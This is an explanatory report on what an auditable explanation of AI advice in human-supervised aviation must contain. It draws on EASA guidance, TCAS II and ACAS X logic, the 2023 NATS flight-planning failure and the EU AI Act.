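# What an auditable explanation of AI advice must contain in human-supervised aviation

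## Who needs an explanation, and what makes it auditable

Pilots and air traffic controllers have long worked with computer aids that warn of conflicts or fly a programmed route. Newer aids use artificial intelligence to propose decisions, such as a turn, a climb or an airport to divert to. The trained person supervising the system, the authority that approved it and any later accident investigator may all want to know why it made a particular recommendation. An auditable explanation is an account of one recommendation that someone who was not present can check against preserved evidence.

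Suppose two aircraft are converging at the same altitude. A system proposes turning one of them twenty degrees to the right, and the instruction goes out unless the controller objects within a few seconds. The controller does not object. A year later, an investigator who has recordings but wasn't in the room asks why the system turned that aircraft and not the other, and why it chose a turn when a climb might have worked.

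*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, includes a worked example from air traffic control. The uses of AI it lists for the control room include aircraft tracking, collision detection and decision support on which aircraft should change its path and how. In that example, each team of controllers handles one sector, a block of airspace, while managers or supervisors watch the wider flow of traffic. The person who supervises the AI, though, is usually the controller at the desk or the pilot in the cockpit.

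### Approval or veto

The controller in the example has a human-on-the-loop role, meaning that the system's choice takes effect unless a supervising person stops or changes it. If the turn had waited on the screen until the controller pressed a key to accept it, the role would have been human-in-the-loop, in which nothing takes effect until a person approves it. The difference matters to the investigator because approval leaves a record of when someone acted, while an unused veto doesn't show whether the controller agreed, was looking at another aircraft, or disagreed but ran out of time.

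Most AI in aviation today only recommends. *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, an overview by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026), describes the uses now being explored in cockpits and control centres as assistance to crews and controllers, and places more advanced automation in the longer term. The overview does not count systems. Because "supervised" can refer to either assistance or more advanced automation, a description of any particular system has to state which one applies. Requiring human approval is also not enough by itself. EASA warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough" without a workable role, including training, alerts and a way to override and recover.

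EASA's own scale is finer. Its *Concept Paper*, Issue 02 (2024), which gives guidance to makers of machine-learning systems, defines levels from 1A to 3B by how much authority the system has, meaning its ability to make decisions without the other party's approval. The scheme does not use the terms "in the loop" and "on the loop", and EASA asks applicants who use them to define them, so the last column below is an interpretation.

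| EASA level | Who decides | Who acts | Who can override | Nearest arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A, augmentation | The person; the system only gathers or analyses information | The person | The person can disregard the information | Human-in-the-loop, loosely, since there is no proposal to approve |
| 1B, assistance | The person, with the system's help in choosing | The person | The person can reject the suggestion | Human-in-the-loop |
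| 2A, cooperation | The person, or the system under the person's direction | The system | The person, at every decision and action | Either one, depending on who decides first |
| 2B, collaboration | The person and the system, each taking some decisions | The person and the system | The person, at every action | Human-on-the-loop |
| 3A, safeguarded automation | The system | The system | The person, for selected decisions, after an alert | A weak form of human-on-the-loop |
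| 3B, non-supervised automation | The system | The system | Nobody | Neither |

EASA's Level 2A covers both human-in-the-loop systems, such as an assistant that configures the aircraft for an approach after the pilot has decided on it, and human-on-the-loop systems, such as an automatic landing that the system decides to continue but the pilot can break off. The person remains accountable for the operation in both kinds of Level 2, even for actions the system took by itself.

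An investigator cannot infer the arrangement from the system's level either, because the level is fixed and reflects the most the system can do, while the degree of automation may change from one phase of flight to the next. A system classified as 2B could do nothing but advise for hours. EASA also allows some automatic execution at Level 1 and treats it as irrelevant to the classification. So the account of a recommendation has to state who could approve or stop it at that moment.

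Guidance for Level 3 is newer. In June 2026 the agency published Proposed Issue 03 of the paper. In the notice that opened it for comment, EASA (2026) described operations in which the human is remote or not present at all. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog summary of the draft, describes one solution, which it calls delegated oversight, in which an independent system replaces the person watching. No human then reads the explanation at the time, and any check by a person comes afterwards.

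### Four readers with different amounts of time

EASA lists four groups who need explanations: the engineers who develop a system, the authorities who approve it, the pilots and controllers who work with it, and the investigators and maintenance staff who examine what it did. These groups differ in how much time they have, and the times that follow are rough illustrations, not regulatory limits.

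Pilots and controllers have the least time for an explanation. They may have seconds to resolve a conflict between aircraft, and perhaps some minutes to choose a diversion airport. Operational explainability is the ability to tell them how the system reached its result, in a usable form and in time. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a US review concerned largely with military operations, distinguishes a live display of what a system is doing from a backward-looking account of its reasons. It concludes that people under high workload generally cannot absorb extensive explanations, which have to wait for a lull before the decision or a review after the action.

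Shorter additions to the display can help. The National Academies cite a 2016 experiment by Mercado and colleagues in which people had to judge when to use an automated agent's advice and when to reject it. Showing the agent's reasoning raised correct use by 11 percent and correct rejection by 12 percent. Adding the agent's uncertainty raised correct use by only another 2 percent, but correct rejection by another 14 percent. That 14 percent gain matters most for a supervisor whose job is to catch bad proposals.

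Researchers disagree about how much of this belongs on a live screen. Some want more real-time information about systems that learn, because the operator's mental picture of such a system goes out of date. Others expect operators to have too little attention to spare during demanding operations, and would move explanations to training and briefings beforehand or debriefings afterwards.

Developers may have months and can run the system on thousands of cases. They want to know which inputs drive which outputs, where the model stops working well and whether its data have biased it. A certification authority reviews much of the same material over weeks or months, but it has to judge behaviour across the whole operational design domain (ODD), the range of operating conditions for which developers designed a learned component. It therefore treats the twenty-degree turn as one sample among many.

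EASA groups investigators with developers and authorities because all of them want a very detailed view of the system's inner workings. That grouping is reasonable as far as detail goes, but an investigator needs the detail about a single past event. A developer who lacks a measurement can usually run the test again, while an investigator may have a year to study the event but cannot repeat it. Post-operational explainability, the ability to show engineers, authorities and investigators afterwards how the system behaved and why, therefore depends on what data someone decided in advance to keep. That data includes the short reason shown on the controller's screen, however crude, because that is what the controller had to go on.

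### Explanations, logs, design arguments and readable models

An explanation, as the term is used here, answers a question about a particular output, such as why the system advised this turn. People often apply the word loosely to related things as well. EASA reserves "explanation" for the information itself and uses "explainability" for the system's capability to supply it.

An accurate log might record that at 14:03:07 the system read two aircraft positions and issued a right turn of twenty degrees, without showing why the turn was not thirty degrees, or to the left. The checklist at the back of the concept paper has separate questions on whether an organisation logs the system's recommendations and whether it explains them to end users.

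A justification of the design is an argument that the system as a whole is fit for use. For a learned component, EASA calls the work behind this argument learning assurance, which consists of planned steps to find and correct errors in the learning process and to show that the result meets its requirements and copes with new data. The argument can be sound even if the turn was wrong, because a system that handles thousands of conflicts well can still mishandle one. The investigator cannot work out what happened in that conflict from evidence about the others.

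An interpretable model is one whose workings a person can follow directly, such as a short set of rules. This helps a great deal, but it does not guarantee a good explanation. MYCIN, an early medical expert system, explained its conclusions by listing the chain of rules it had followed. According to the National Academies, such traces improved users' trust and insight, but critics thought they rested on a narrow idea of what people want from an explanation. Some researchers call the extreme cases soliloquies, which give listeners more than they want or present reasoning in terms they do not understand. An investigator with a year to work might be glad of a soliloquy, but a controller with ten seconds has no use for one.

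Deep neural networks learn their behaviour as a very large set of numerical weights, so they have no comparable chain of rules to print. Engineers often use a separate method to explain them, and its explanation can differ from the process it describes.

### Three tests of an auditable explanation

EASA defines auditability as a system's ability to undergo assessment of its learning algorithms, data and design processes. That definition suits a certification authority, but the investigator asking about one turn needs a narrower one that applies to a single recommendation. The account of that recommendation must be complete enough to check, firmly tied to preserved evidence, and faithful.

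An explanation is complete when a reader can get from the inputs to the output without guessing at a step, so it need not be exhaustive. Assumptions, data provenance and excluded options are easy to leave out. Assumptions are what the system took as true without checking, such as that the aircraft would hold its speed through the turn. EASA counts them, along with a system's limitations, among the things that users and authorities need to understand. Data provenance is the record of where and when each input originated and how it changed before use, such as that the wind figure came from a forecast four hours old. Excluded options are alternatives that the system did not recommend, such as a climb that it dropped because another aircraft occupied the level above.

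An option can be missing because the system never generated it, because it broke a rule or because it scored worse, and the account should state which. If the climb scored slightly worse than the turn, the investigator can dispute the scoring, but if the system never generated the climb, the controller could not have seen it on the screen. EASA accepts that a Level 1B system may present only a subset of the possible alternatives, so a missing option is not necessarily a malfunction.

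A single confidence figure can also leave an account incomplete, because an investigator can't tell from "ninety percent confident" which kinds of doubt the system had allowed for. The National Academies, following a model by Endsley and Jones, separate doubt about the data, about the system's interpretation of them, about its projection of what happens next, and about whether the chosen action will work. In the example, a radar report might have arrived late, the software might have matched it to the wrong aircraft, the wind might have shifted, or the pilot might have been slow to turn.

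Readers can check an explanation only if the evidence behind it has been kept. If it cites a wind forecast that nobody saved, they have to take it on trust. The checklist in the concept paper therefore covers whether an organisation can trace which data and which model led to a recommendation. An investigator who has the inputs and the exact software version can attempt a replay, which means running that version on the recorded inputs to reproduce its output. EASA's 2024 guidance helps because it covers only models that have stopped learning by the time of approval, so the model does not drift from the version that advised the controller. Exact replay also needs a deterministic system, one that gives identical outputs for identical inputs.

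A successful replay shows that the system would propose the same turn again, but not that the stated reason was the real one. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what actually produced the output, rather than how plausible it sounds. For example, the controller's screen might read "turn right, traffic ahead" when there is traffic ahead. But the system may have proposed the turn because it learned from past recordings that controllers in that sector nearly always turn aircraft right, perhaps to avoid a restricted area that has since closed. The explanation would then be unfaithful, even though it described the traffic correctly.

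One way to test the stated reason is to replay the case without the other aircraft. If the system still proposes the turn, the stated reason looks doubtful. The result is better evidence than the wording of the message, but it is not conclusive, because a third aircraft might have required the same turn, or the altered scene might be so unlike the training data that the system's response means little.

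Readers cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful from how it sounds. According to the National Academies, explanations can increase trust, at the risk of over-reliance, even when they give the reader no meaningful new information. A system that talks "like a pilot" can likewise gain credibility regardless of what it tells the crew. A controller's statement that the reason seemed sensible is therefore weak evidence about the system, though it may explain why the controller allowed the turn.

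## How conventionally certified systems account for what they did

Aviation authorities have approved decision-making software for decades, and most of it gives no reasons for what it does. A conventionally certified system has no learned component, and its developers win approval by showing that its behaviour follows from written requirements. When the system acts, the pilot or controller sees the result, but someone has to look up the reason in design documents, which are usually kept far from the cockpit.

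### From a hazard to a tested line of code

Two industry documents describe the usual way to build a conventionally certified system. ARP4754B, which the engineering society SAE International issued in 2023, covers aircraft and their systems as a whole. DO-178C, which the standards body RTCA issued in 2011, covers airborne software. Authorities accept this approach as a way of meeting the law, though neither document is law.

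Certification starts with a safety assessment. Engineers list the system's functions, work out what would happen if each one failed or misbehaved, and classify the worst effect by severity. For hardware, they can estimate how often a part will fail, and a catastrophic failure must be expected less than about once in a billion flight hours. Software doesn't wear out, and engineers have no accepted way to calculate the chance that it contains a mistake. They therefore give it an assurance level, which sets how rigorous the development work must be and rises with the harm a failure could do.

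| Assurance level | Worst effect of a failure | DO-178C objectives to meet | How thoroughly tests must exercise the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Every condition in every decision, with proof that it can change the outcome by itself |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every outcome of every decision |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No set measure |
| E | None | 0 | No set measure |

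Requirements come next. For example, the collision-avoidance unit on an airliner can tell a pilot to climb or descend. An instruction to descend close to the ground could cause a crash, so one requirement forbids the unit from giving it below roughly 1,100 feet. Engineers break that requirement into more detailed ones, such as one specifying which altimeter supplies the height. Programmers then write code for each detailed requirement. Testers feed the unit data for a low height and a threatening aircraft above, and check that it does not advise a descent.

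Developers also record the links between all these items and must be able to follow them in both directions. A reviewer can start from a requirement and check that someone has implemented and tested it, or start from a line of code and find the requirement that explains why it is there. If the code traces to no requirement, the developers must remove it or justify it. Some detailed requirements have no parent requirement because they come from a design choice. DO-178C calls these derived requirements and expects developers to justify them and show them to the safety engineers, who might spot a hazard that the programmers missed.

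This works well for an investigator. If a unit did not advise a descent at 900 feet, the investigator can trace that behaviour to the code, the code to the requirement, and the requirement to the hazard, without having met anyone who worked on the system. But no message tells the crew at the time that the software suppressed the advice to descend because the ground was near.

Even for the investigator, traceability shows only that the code does what the requirement specifies, and the requirement may be wrong. Developers are supposed to check the requirement separately, and they may justify a particular number in it by calculation, simulation or engineering judgement alone.

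CS 25.1302, the European rule on equipment that pilots use in large aeroplanes, requires clear, usable information and behaviour that is predictable and unambiguous wherever it matters to the operation. Pilots must also be able to intervene, and the design must help them manage their own errors. A system can meet these requirements without giving reasons for what it does, provided trained pilots know what it will do. This is reasonable as long as a training manual can describe the system's behaviour.

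### How TCAS II arrives at "climb"

The unit in the example above is the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, TCAS II. It sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft and works independently of air traffic control, as a last resort when normal separation has failed. At least 25,000 aircraft carry it, according to the *ACAS Guide* (2025), a handbook from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation. TCAS II issues traffic advisories, which alert the crew to look for another aircraft, and resolution advisories, which give instructions for avoiding it.

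The main quantity behind both is the time left until the two aircraft are closest, which engineers call tau:

tau (seconds) = 3,600 × distance (nautical miles) ÷ closing speed (knots)

Time works better than distance because a fast jet five miles away is more urgent than a light aircraft at the same distance. The threshold depends on altitude. In a 2024 summary, the FAA, the US aviation regulator, gives a range of 15 to 35 seconds for resolution advisories.

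Suppose an airliner is flying level at 8,000 feet. Another aircraft is also in level flight, 200 feet below and three nautical miles ahead, and the two are closing at 480 knots.

1. The software divides distance by closing speed and gets 22.5 seconds. The threshold at this altitude is 25 seconds, so the aircraft passes the range test for a threat.
2. It compares altitudes. The gap of 200 feet is below the 600-foot limit, so the other aircraft is now officially a threat.
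3. It projects a climb and a descent. Both projections assume that the pilot starts to respond within five seconds, with a gentle quarter-g pull or push, and settles at 1,500 feet per minute. A climb gains about 400 feet in the time available, for a separation of about 600 feet. A descent would cross the other aircraft's altitude and end only about 200 feet below it. The target here is 350 feet, so the software chooses up.
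4. It looks for the mildest upward advisory that reaches the target. Merely forbidding a descent would leave the gap at 200 feet, so the advisory is "climb".

The real software is more complicated. It uses an adjusted formula for aircraft that drift together slowly, since their tau may stay high until they are very close, and it can drop a threat that will pass well to one side. But because the rules are written down, an engineer auditing the system can follow the logic with the standard and a pocket calculator.

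The pilot hears "Climb, climb" and sees which vertical speeds to fly and which to avoid. The unit does not report the 22.5 seconds or the descent it rejected, and with five seconds to react the pilot is probably better off without them. But the wording matters a great deal. An earlier version of TCAS II used the advisory "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" to tell pilots to reduce their rate of climb or descent. According to EUROCONTROL, some pilots increased the rate instead and made things worse. The designers replaced it with "Level off, level off", which always calls for level flight, even when a smaller correction would be enough. They gave up that precision to get an instruction pilots would not misread. Adding a reason to the old message would have given pilots more to listen to and might not have fixed the confusion.

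A TCAS advisory is normally human-in-the-loop because the pilot has to fly it. The pilot's approval is unusual, though, because procedures tell pilots to comply at once unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. On some Airbus aircraft the autopilot can fly the advisory, which makes the arrangement human-on-the-loop.

The unit reports its advisory to radar stations on the ground, and the aircraft's flight recorder stores it. These records show what the unit advised and when, but not the projected descent or the 200 feet that ruled it out. To recover those, an investigator has to run the published logic on the tracks of the two aircraft. The result may be slightly off, because radar tracks differ from the ranges and altitudes the unit measured.

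Engineers tuned the TCAS II logic by hand over many years, adding special cases as they learned from trials and airline service, and the justification for some of its rules of thumb has been lost. An investigator can still trace an advisory to the exact rule that produced it, but may not be able to find out why the rule exists.

### ACAS X and the table nobody wrote

ACAS X is the family of systems that succeeds TCAS II. Its designers described how aircraft tend to move and how bad various outcomes would be, and had a computer work out the best advisory for every situation in advance, instead of writing rules for when to advise a climb. According to EUROCONTROL, the version for airliners, ACAS Xa, joined TCAS II in the international standards in November 2022, and Europe approved it for use in March 2025.

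The calculation, in outline, goes like this. The designers describe a situation by a handful of quantities: the difference in altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the time until they are closest, and the advisory already on display. A probabilistic model gives the chance of each situation one second later, allowing for pilots who respond late or aircraft that turn out to be levelling off. A set of costs says how undesirable things are. A collision costs a great deal, an alert costs a little, and reversing an advisory from "climb" to "descend" has a cost of its own. The computer then works backward from the moment of closest approach and fills in a table with the formula

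Q(s, a) = C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × min Q(s′, a′)

Here Q(s, a) is the total expected cost of giving advisory a in situation s. It is the immediate cost C plus the average cost of what may follow, with each possible next situation s′ weighted by its probability P, assuming the unit then selects the advisory a′ with the lowest expected cost.

The unit does none of this optimising in flight. SESAR, the European air traffic research programme, describes two modules. One tracks the surrounding traffic, and the other decides which advisory to issue, if any. Because the tracks are uncertain, the tracking module passes on several possible situations, each with a weight. The second module looks up the costs for each situation, averages them, adds some penalties calculated in real time, and selects the advisory with the lowest total cost.

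An example with invented numbers shows how this differs from a threshold. Suppose a collision carries a penalty of 1 and any alert a penalty of 0.01. The chance of collision is 2 percent if the unit stays silent, 0.5 percent if it advises a climb and 1.2 percent if it advises a descent. The expected penalties are 0.020, 0.015 and 0.022, so the unit advises a climb. If the chance under silence had been only 1 percent, the expected penalty for silence would have been 0.010, and the unit would have stayed silent. The timing of the alert comes from this calculation, so no document contains a rule such as "advise a climb at 22.5 seconds".

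The standard for ACAS X includes both the table and the procedures for using it, and a manufacturer has to show the certification authority that its unit implements both correctly. The code can be traced to a table entry, and the entry to the standard, as tightly as in any other software. The trace ends at the number in that entry. Nobody chose that number directly, though people chose the costs and the model behind it and can defend those choices.

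Confidence in the numbers comes from simulation. ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, based its adoption of ACAS X on extensive evaluations, which indicated that ACAS Xa would cut the probability of a near mid-air collision by about 20 percent compared with the latest TCAS II, and give fewer unnecessary alerts and reversals. SESAR tested successive versions in European conditions, using indicators of safety and compatibility with normal operations, each with a proposed acceptability threshold. These results are good evidence for replacing TCAS II, but they do not explain why the system issued any particular advisory.

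In one respect, an investigator is better off with ACAS X than with TCAS II. The ACAS X table holds a cost for every advisory, including those it did not issue, so an investigator who has reconstructed the situation can read the margin between "climb" and "descend". The investigator could also change a cost in the model, recompute the table and see whether the advisory changes. The resulting explanation, that a climb had the lowest expected cost under the model, is exact, but most pilots would find it unsatisfying.

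ACAS X complicates the usual contrast between certified software and machine learning. EASA lists limits to human understanding among the challenges of machine learning, and attributes them to the models' complexity and the randomness in how they are produced. ACAS X lacks that randomness, since the same model and costs always yield the same table, but the table is complex too, with far too many entries for anyone to read as rules. EASA is developing learning assurance partly to replace the chain from requirement to code, which training breaks. ACAS X keeps that chain intact, but following it does not reveal a reason in the everyday sense.

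### The UK flight-planning failure of 28 August 2023

An explanation has to do more after a breakdown than after a correct advisory, because people need it to fix something. On a bank holiday Monday in August 2023, the UK's main air traffic provider, NATS, lost the system that prepares flight plans for its controllers. The *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), by a panel set up by the UK regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority, found that the failure affected over 700,000 people and likely cost £75 million to £100 million in total. The software used no AI and gave no advice, but the case is useful here because the investigators eventually found an exact cause, while the engineers on shift had great difficulty finding any.

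The system picked out the UK part of each flight's route. At 08:32 it received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The message contained the route the airline had filed and a longer version to which a central European system had added waypoints, the named positions that define a route. The software found where the flight would enter UK airspace. It then searched for the exit by taking candidate waypoints from the longer version and checking whether each also appeared in the filed route.

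The true exit point, SITET, did not appear in the filed route, because the European system had added it. The next candidate, ETRAT, was not there either. The third was DVL, the code for Deauville in France. The software matched it to Devil's Lake in North Dakota, which was in the filed route and has the same code but is some 4,000 nautical miles from Deauville. The flight now appeared to leave UK airspace long before it entered. The software raised a critical error and shut itself off so that no corrupt data would reach controllers.

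A backup with separate hardware and its own power supply took over, but it ran the same software, received the same flight plan and did the same thing. Both systems were down within about 20 seconds. Staff could still type plans in by hand, but only at about 60 an hour, compared with around 800 at normal busy times, so NATS had to restrict traffic. In its own investigation, NATS found no safety incidents that resulted from the failure, so in that sense the design worked.

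Finding the fault took much longer. NATS has three levels of engineering support, and the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, is the fourth.

| Who | When they joined, counting from the failure | What they knew | What they achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1, on site | At once | The basics of 50 to 60 systems | Restarted the software, without success |
| Level 2, on call at home | 34 minutes by phone, 3 hours 15 minutes in person | About five systems in more depth | Restarted the servers, without success |
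| Level 3, design expert | 3 hours 21 minutes | This system in detail | Found the error message, but had never seen it before |
| Level 4, manufacturer | 4 hours 7 minutes | This system, the message switch that fed it, and how the two interact | Had the operator isolate the faulty message 19 minutes later |

The failed system's log entry gave the time and an array of data, but NATS concedes that it did not describe the nature of the problem. The message switch kept the faulty plan at the front of a queue and resent it whenever the connection came back, which knocked the system out each time. Engineers had set up a second queue to hold incoming plans and believed that no plans were reaching the system. They therefore ruled out a single bad flight plan, which was the actual cause, and looked for a more complicated fault.

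At 12:58, when the manufacturer told the operator how to isolate the message, they knew the system would run without it, but nobody knew what was wrong with it. Automatic processing resumed at 14:27, and NATS published its explanation of the two DVL waypoints a week later. The repair had needed much less explanation than the report did. A log entry that named the flight and recorded that the system had stopped while processing its flight plan might have been enough for the first engineer on the scene.

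The poor log was only one cause of the delay. The panel also lists the absence of the Level 2 engineer, who was at home for the holiday and needed an hour and a half to reach the site, and procedures that brought in the manufacturer last. Another cause was a lack of clear documents on which system connected to which. NATS rated this lack as a minor finding and calls an up-to-date map of all its systems "effectively impossible". The panel thought the finding was major. It is surely right where someone has to explain a fault between two systems, because good documents about each system separately will not help.

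Because the software was deterministic, investigators could afterwards list the six features that a flight plan must combine to cause this failure. Without any one of them, the plan would have gone through. They could also trace the failure back through the design documents, where they found that NATS had foreseen duplicate waypoint names. A design guide described how the software should handle them, but according to the CAA review, the manufacturer acknowledged that it had missed that logic when writing the code.

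NATS reports that the individual steps in its guide "were not fully formalised as requirements in their own right", which probably explains how a documented requirement could go missing in a process built on traceability. The formal requirement was the broader one that the system should work out the UK part of the route. Tracing follows formal requirements, so a step that exists only in a supporting guide can be lost without leaving a gap in the records.

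NATS and the manufacturer argued that no reasonable test would have caught the fault, since the system had processed over 15 million flight plans without meeting this combination. The panel was not persuaded and recommended that NATS review how it assures its software. The rarity of the combination strongly supports the argument about testing, but a reviewer tracing the guide to the code step by step could have found the missing logic without seeing such a flight plan.

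The official explanation also turned out to be incomplete. In June 2024 a NATS engineer rebuilt the original 2018 version of the system in a simulator and fed it the same flight plan. The system set the plan aside for manual handling and kept processing the others. The 2018 software lacked the logic for duplicate names, as everyone had thought, but it had a separate check that rejected the resulting route as nonsensical. NATS had not known about this check, which the manufacturer left out when it rewrote much of the code for an airspace change in 2021. Tests with over 400,000 flight plans did not reveal the loss. The regulator had audited neither the 2018 system nor the 2021 change because it thought them unlikely to introduce significant safety risks.

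Until then, investigators had relied on the manufacturer's statement that the fault dated from 2018 and had simply been carried along. Ten months after the event, the replay showed that this was wrong. Determinism makes such a question answerable, but this one was answered only because someone still had the old software, the old configuration and the original message, and thought to put them together.

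### Assumptions, data provenance and excluded options

Conventional certification deals best with assumptions. Developers have to write them down and check them, so an investigator can look up the five seconds that TCAS II allows a pilot to respond and compare them with the recording. The account of a single event leaves these assumptions out, though. If a pilot takes eight seconds, the unit may strengthen its advisory, but its output won't show that the first advisory was based on a five-second response. Developers can also only write down the assumptions they know they are making. The UK software in effect relied on the assumption that a matching code meant the same place, although no one had intended this and the design guide provided against it.

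Provenance records are usually excellent for the software itself, since developers must be able to say which version is in service and what went into it. For the data that pass through the software, certification specifies what kind of source each input should have and how accurate it should be, but does not normally require a record of where a particular value came from. A TCAS unit, for example, takes the other aircraft's altitude from that aircraft's transponder, which may report in steps of 25 or 100 feet, and the pilot can't see which. In the UK case, all the evidence survived. The faulty message contained both the filed route and the added waypoints, and NATS could print both in its report. However, the engineers had no link from the error to the message on the day.

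Rejected options are the least well accounted for. TCAS II works out a descent and discards it, and ACAS X holds a cost for every advisory it doesn't give, but the pilot sees none of this and the usual records don't include it. An investigator can recover it only by replay.

Designers also exclude some options years before any event, and these may be harder to recover. The panel asked why the UK system could not have set one bad plan aside and kept going. According to the CAA's review, NATS answered that once the error had occurred, the software could not finish the checks that would have removed the plan from the queue. It also could not determine whether one plan was affected or many, so NATS considered stopping the safest course. The panel still thought the design should have isolated the plan. The 2018 version had done so by catching the impossible route before it caused an error, but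 neither NATS nor the panel knew that when NATS gave its reasons.

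## What European rules ask an explanation to tell the pilot or controller

EASA's draft rules for AI would require developers to give pilots and controllers the reasons that conventionally certified systems leave out. The rules' objectives on explanations go back to the concept paper EASA issued in 2024.

### Four documents and their legal force

EASA published Issue 02 of the concept paper on 6 March 2024, according to *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a presentation by Waller, an EASA representative. The concept paper is guidance, not law. EASA describes it as a first set of usable objectives and warns that following it does not guarantee approval. EASA may still apply it to a project through a certification review item, a document that sets out how one applicant will deal with a point the existing rules do not cover.

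EASA followed with the first proposed rules on 10 November 2025, in notice of proposed amendment NPA 2025-07. Its full title, given in the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025), names detailed specifications, acceptable means of compliance and guidance material. In EASA's usage, a specification sets out what an applicant must achieve, a means of compliance describes one accepted way to achieve it, and guidance explains both. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported that public comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not published its responses by September.

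NPA 2025-07 is general. EASA told the trade publisher Halldale, for *Navigating the Runway*, that a second proposal would link the framework to existing aviation regulations. The agency had planned it for 2026, but it had not appeared when Ryan wrote in September. The second proposal matters because EASA lists the regulations on aircrew, controller licensing, air traffic management and aerodromes among those to be amended.

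| Document | Date | What it covers | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Paper, Issue 02 | March 2024 | Machine learning at Levels 1 and 2 | Guidance, not binding |
| NPA 2025-07 | November 2025 | General specifications for Levels 1 and 2 | Draft; EASA's responses to comments outstanding in September 2026 |
| Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | June 2026 | More AI techniques, and Level 3 | Draft guidance; comments closed in August 2026 |
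| Second proposal | Planned for 2026 | Application to each field of aviation | Not yet published in September 2026 |

Proposed Issue 03 extends the guidance beyond machine learning, the only kind of AI that Issue 02 covered. The additions EASA names include reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit knowledge. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, the draft also covers large language models but strictly limits how critical their tasks may be. It still separates explanations for the person using the system from explanations for engineers, authorities and investigators.

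The draft would also allow a system that makes operations safer overall to meet an assurance level one step lower than otherwise required, unless a failure could be catastrophic. Because the depth of most of the guidance depends on that level, such a system might also face lighter explanation requirements.

A smaller change, shown on a slide by Waller, moves "interaction with AI" from the ethics objectives to the explainability objectives. Telling people they are dealing with an AI would then presumably become part of explaining it. The slide also shows over-reliance moving to the human-factors objectives.

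### How the AI Act reaches the cockpit

The European Union's AI Act, a general law that entered into force in August 2024, sets strict requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. Three of its articles are relevant to explanations.

- Article 12 requires systems to log events automatically, which matters mostly to investigators.
- Article 13 requires enough transparency for the organisation using a system, such as an airline, to interpret its output and use it properly. The instructions must also cover the system's limitations and, where applicable, its ability to provide information that helps explain an output.
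- Article 14 concerns the people who oversee the system. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, stay alert to the temptation to over-rely on it, and override or stop it.

Article 14 is therefore the closest to what a pilot or controller needs, but it doesn't prescribe a reason for every recommendation.

These articles apply to the maker of a certified cockpit system only indirectly, through Article 108, which amends Regulation 2018/1139, the EU's basic law on civil aviation. The amendment, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 108*, adds a similar paragraph to six articles of that law, covering aircraft, air traffic management and drones. When the European Commission adopts detailed rules on AI safety components in those fields, the high-risk requirements "shall be taken into account", which leaves the Commission room to adapt them. Article 14 will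 therefore apply to a manufacturer as an aviation requirement, in whatever form EASA's specifications give it.

In July 2026 an amending law, often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, extended the same duty to seven more articles of the aviation regulation, covering matters such as air operations, aerodromes and controllers. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, an annotated copy of the amendments, describes this as a technical correction that leaves aviation's own authorities and approval procedures in place. EASA had designed NPA 2025-07 for the fields in the original Article 108 and aimed to extend it to others later, so the amendment makes that extension more urgent.

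For equipment approved under the aviation regulation, the Commission has had to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account since 27 July 2026. Manufacturers and air traffic providers will have to comply from the date set in the aviation rules, which do not exist yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives 2 August 2028 as the start of the high-risk obligations for AI used as a safety component in products and names aviation equipment as an example, but that date applies only to products that the Act regulates directly.

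The same law narrowed the definition of a safety component. According to recital 7 of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems intended only to assist users or improve performance do not. A tool that proposes turns to keep aircraft apart clearly has a safety function, but one that suggests a cheaper cruising level probably doesn't.

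A diversion assistant is harder to classify. Its maker could describe it as help for a busy crew, but that may not exempt it from the high-risk obligations. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) says that such functions are exempt only if their failure poses no risk to health or safety, and a bad choice of airport could pose one. EASA's guidance covers safety-related machine learning whether or not it counts as a safety component under the AI Act.

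### Learning assurance comes before explanation

Learning assurance is EASA's substitute for tracing code to requirements, which fails for a neural network because nobody writes its weights to satisfy particular requirements. Engineers draw it as a W, with one V for the data and the training and another for putting the model into service. In outline, the steps are these:

1. The developers write requirements for the learned component and define its operational design domain (ODD).
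2. They collect data and check that the data are accurate, cover the ODD and represent what the system will meet in service.
3. They train the model, and test it on data that played no part in the training. The tests also cover robustness, meaning that the model still behaves acceptably when its inputs are noisy or unusual.
4. They convert the model into the form that will run on the operational hardware, and verify it again, because the conversion can change its results.
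5. They integrate it with the rest of the system and monitor it in service.

A declared ODD partly makes up for the lost traceability. An investigator can't trace the twenty-degree turn to a rule, but can check whether the developers had tested the system for the conditions the two aircraft were flying in. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* calls the ODD a "proxy" for traceability, but it is much weaker than tracing advice to a requirement. A requirement can show why a conventional unit did not advise a descent at 900 feet, while the ODD shows only that 900 feet was within the range the developers had covered.

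According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), EASA wants evidence that the operational design domain (ODD) contains no safety gaps, and suggests dividing it into small cells and checking the data in each one. This is hard to show because each added quantity multiplies the number of cells. Suppose a developer describes a conflict between aircraft by five quantities, such as altitude and closing speed, and splits each into ten bands. That makes 100,000 cells, which need ten million examples at a hundred per cell. With ten quantities, there are ten billion cells, which need a trillion examples.

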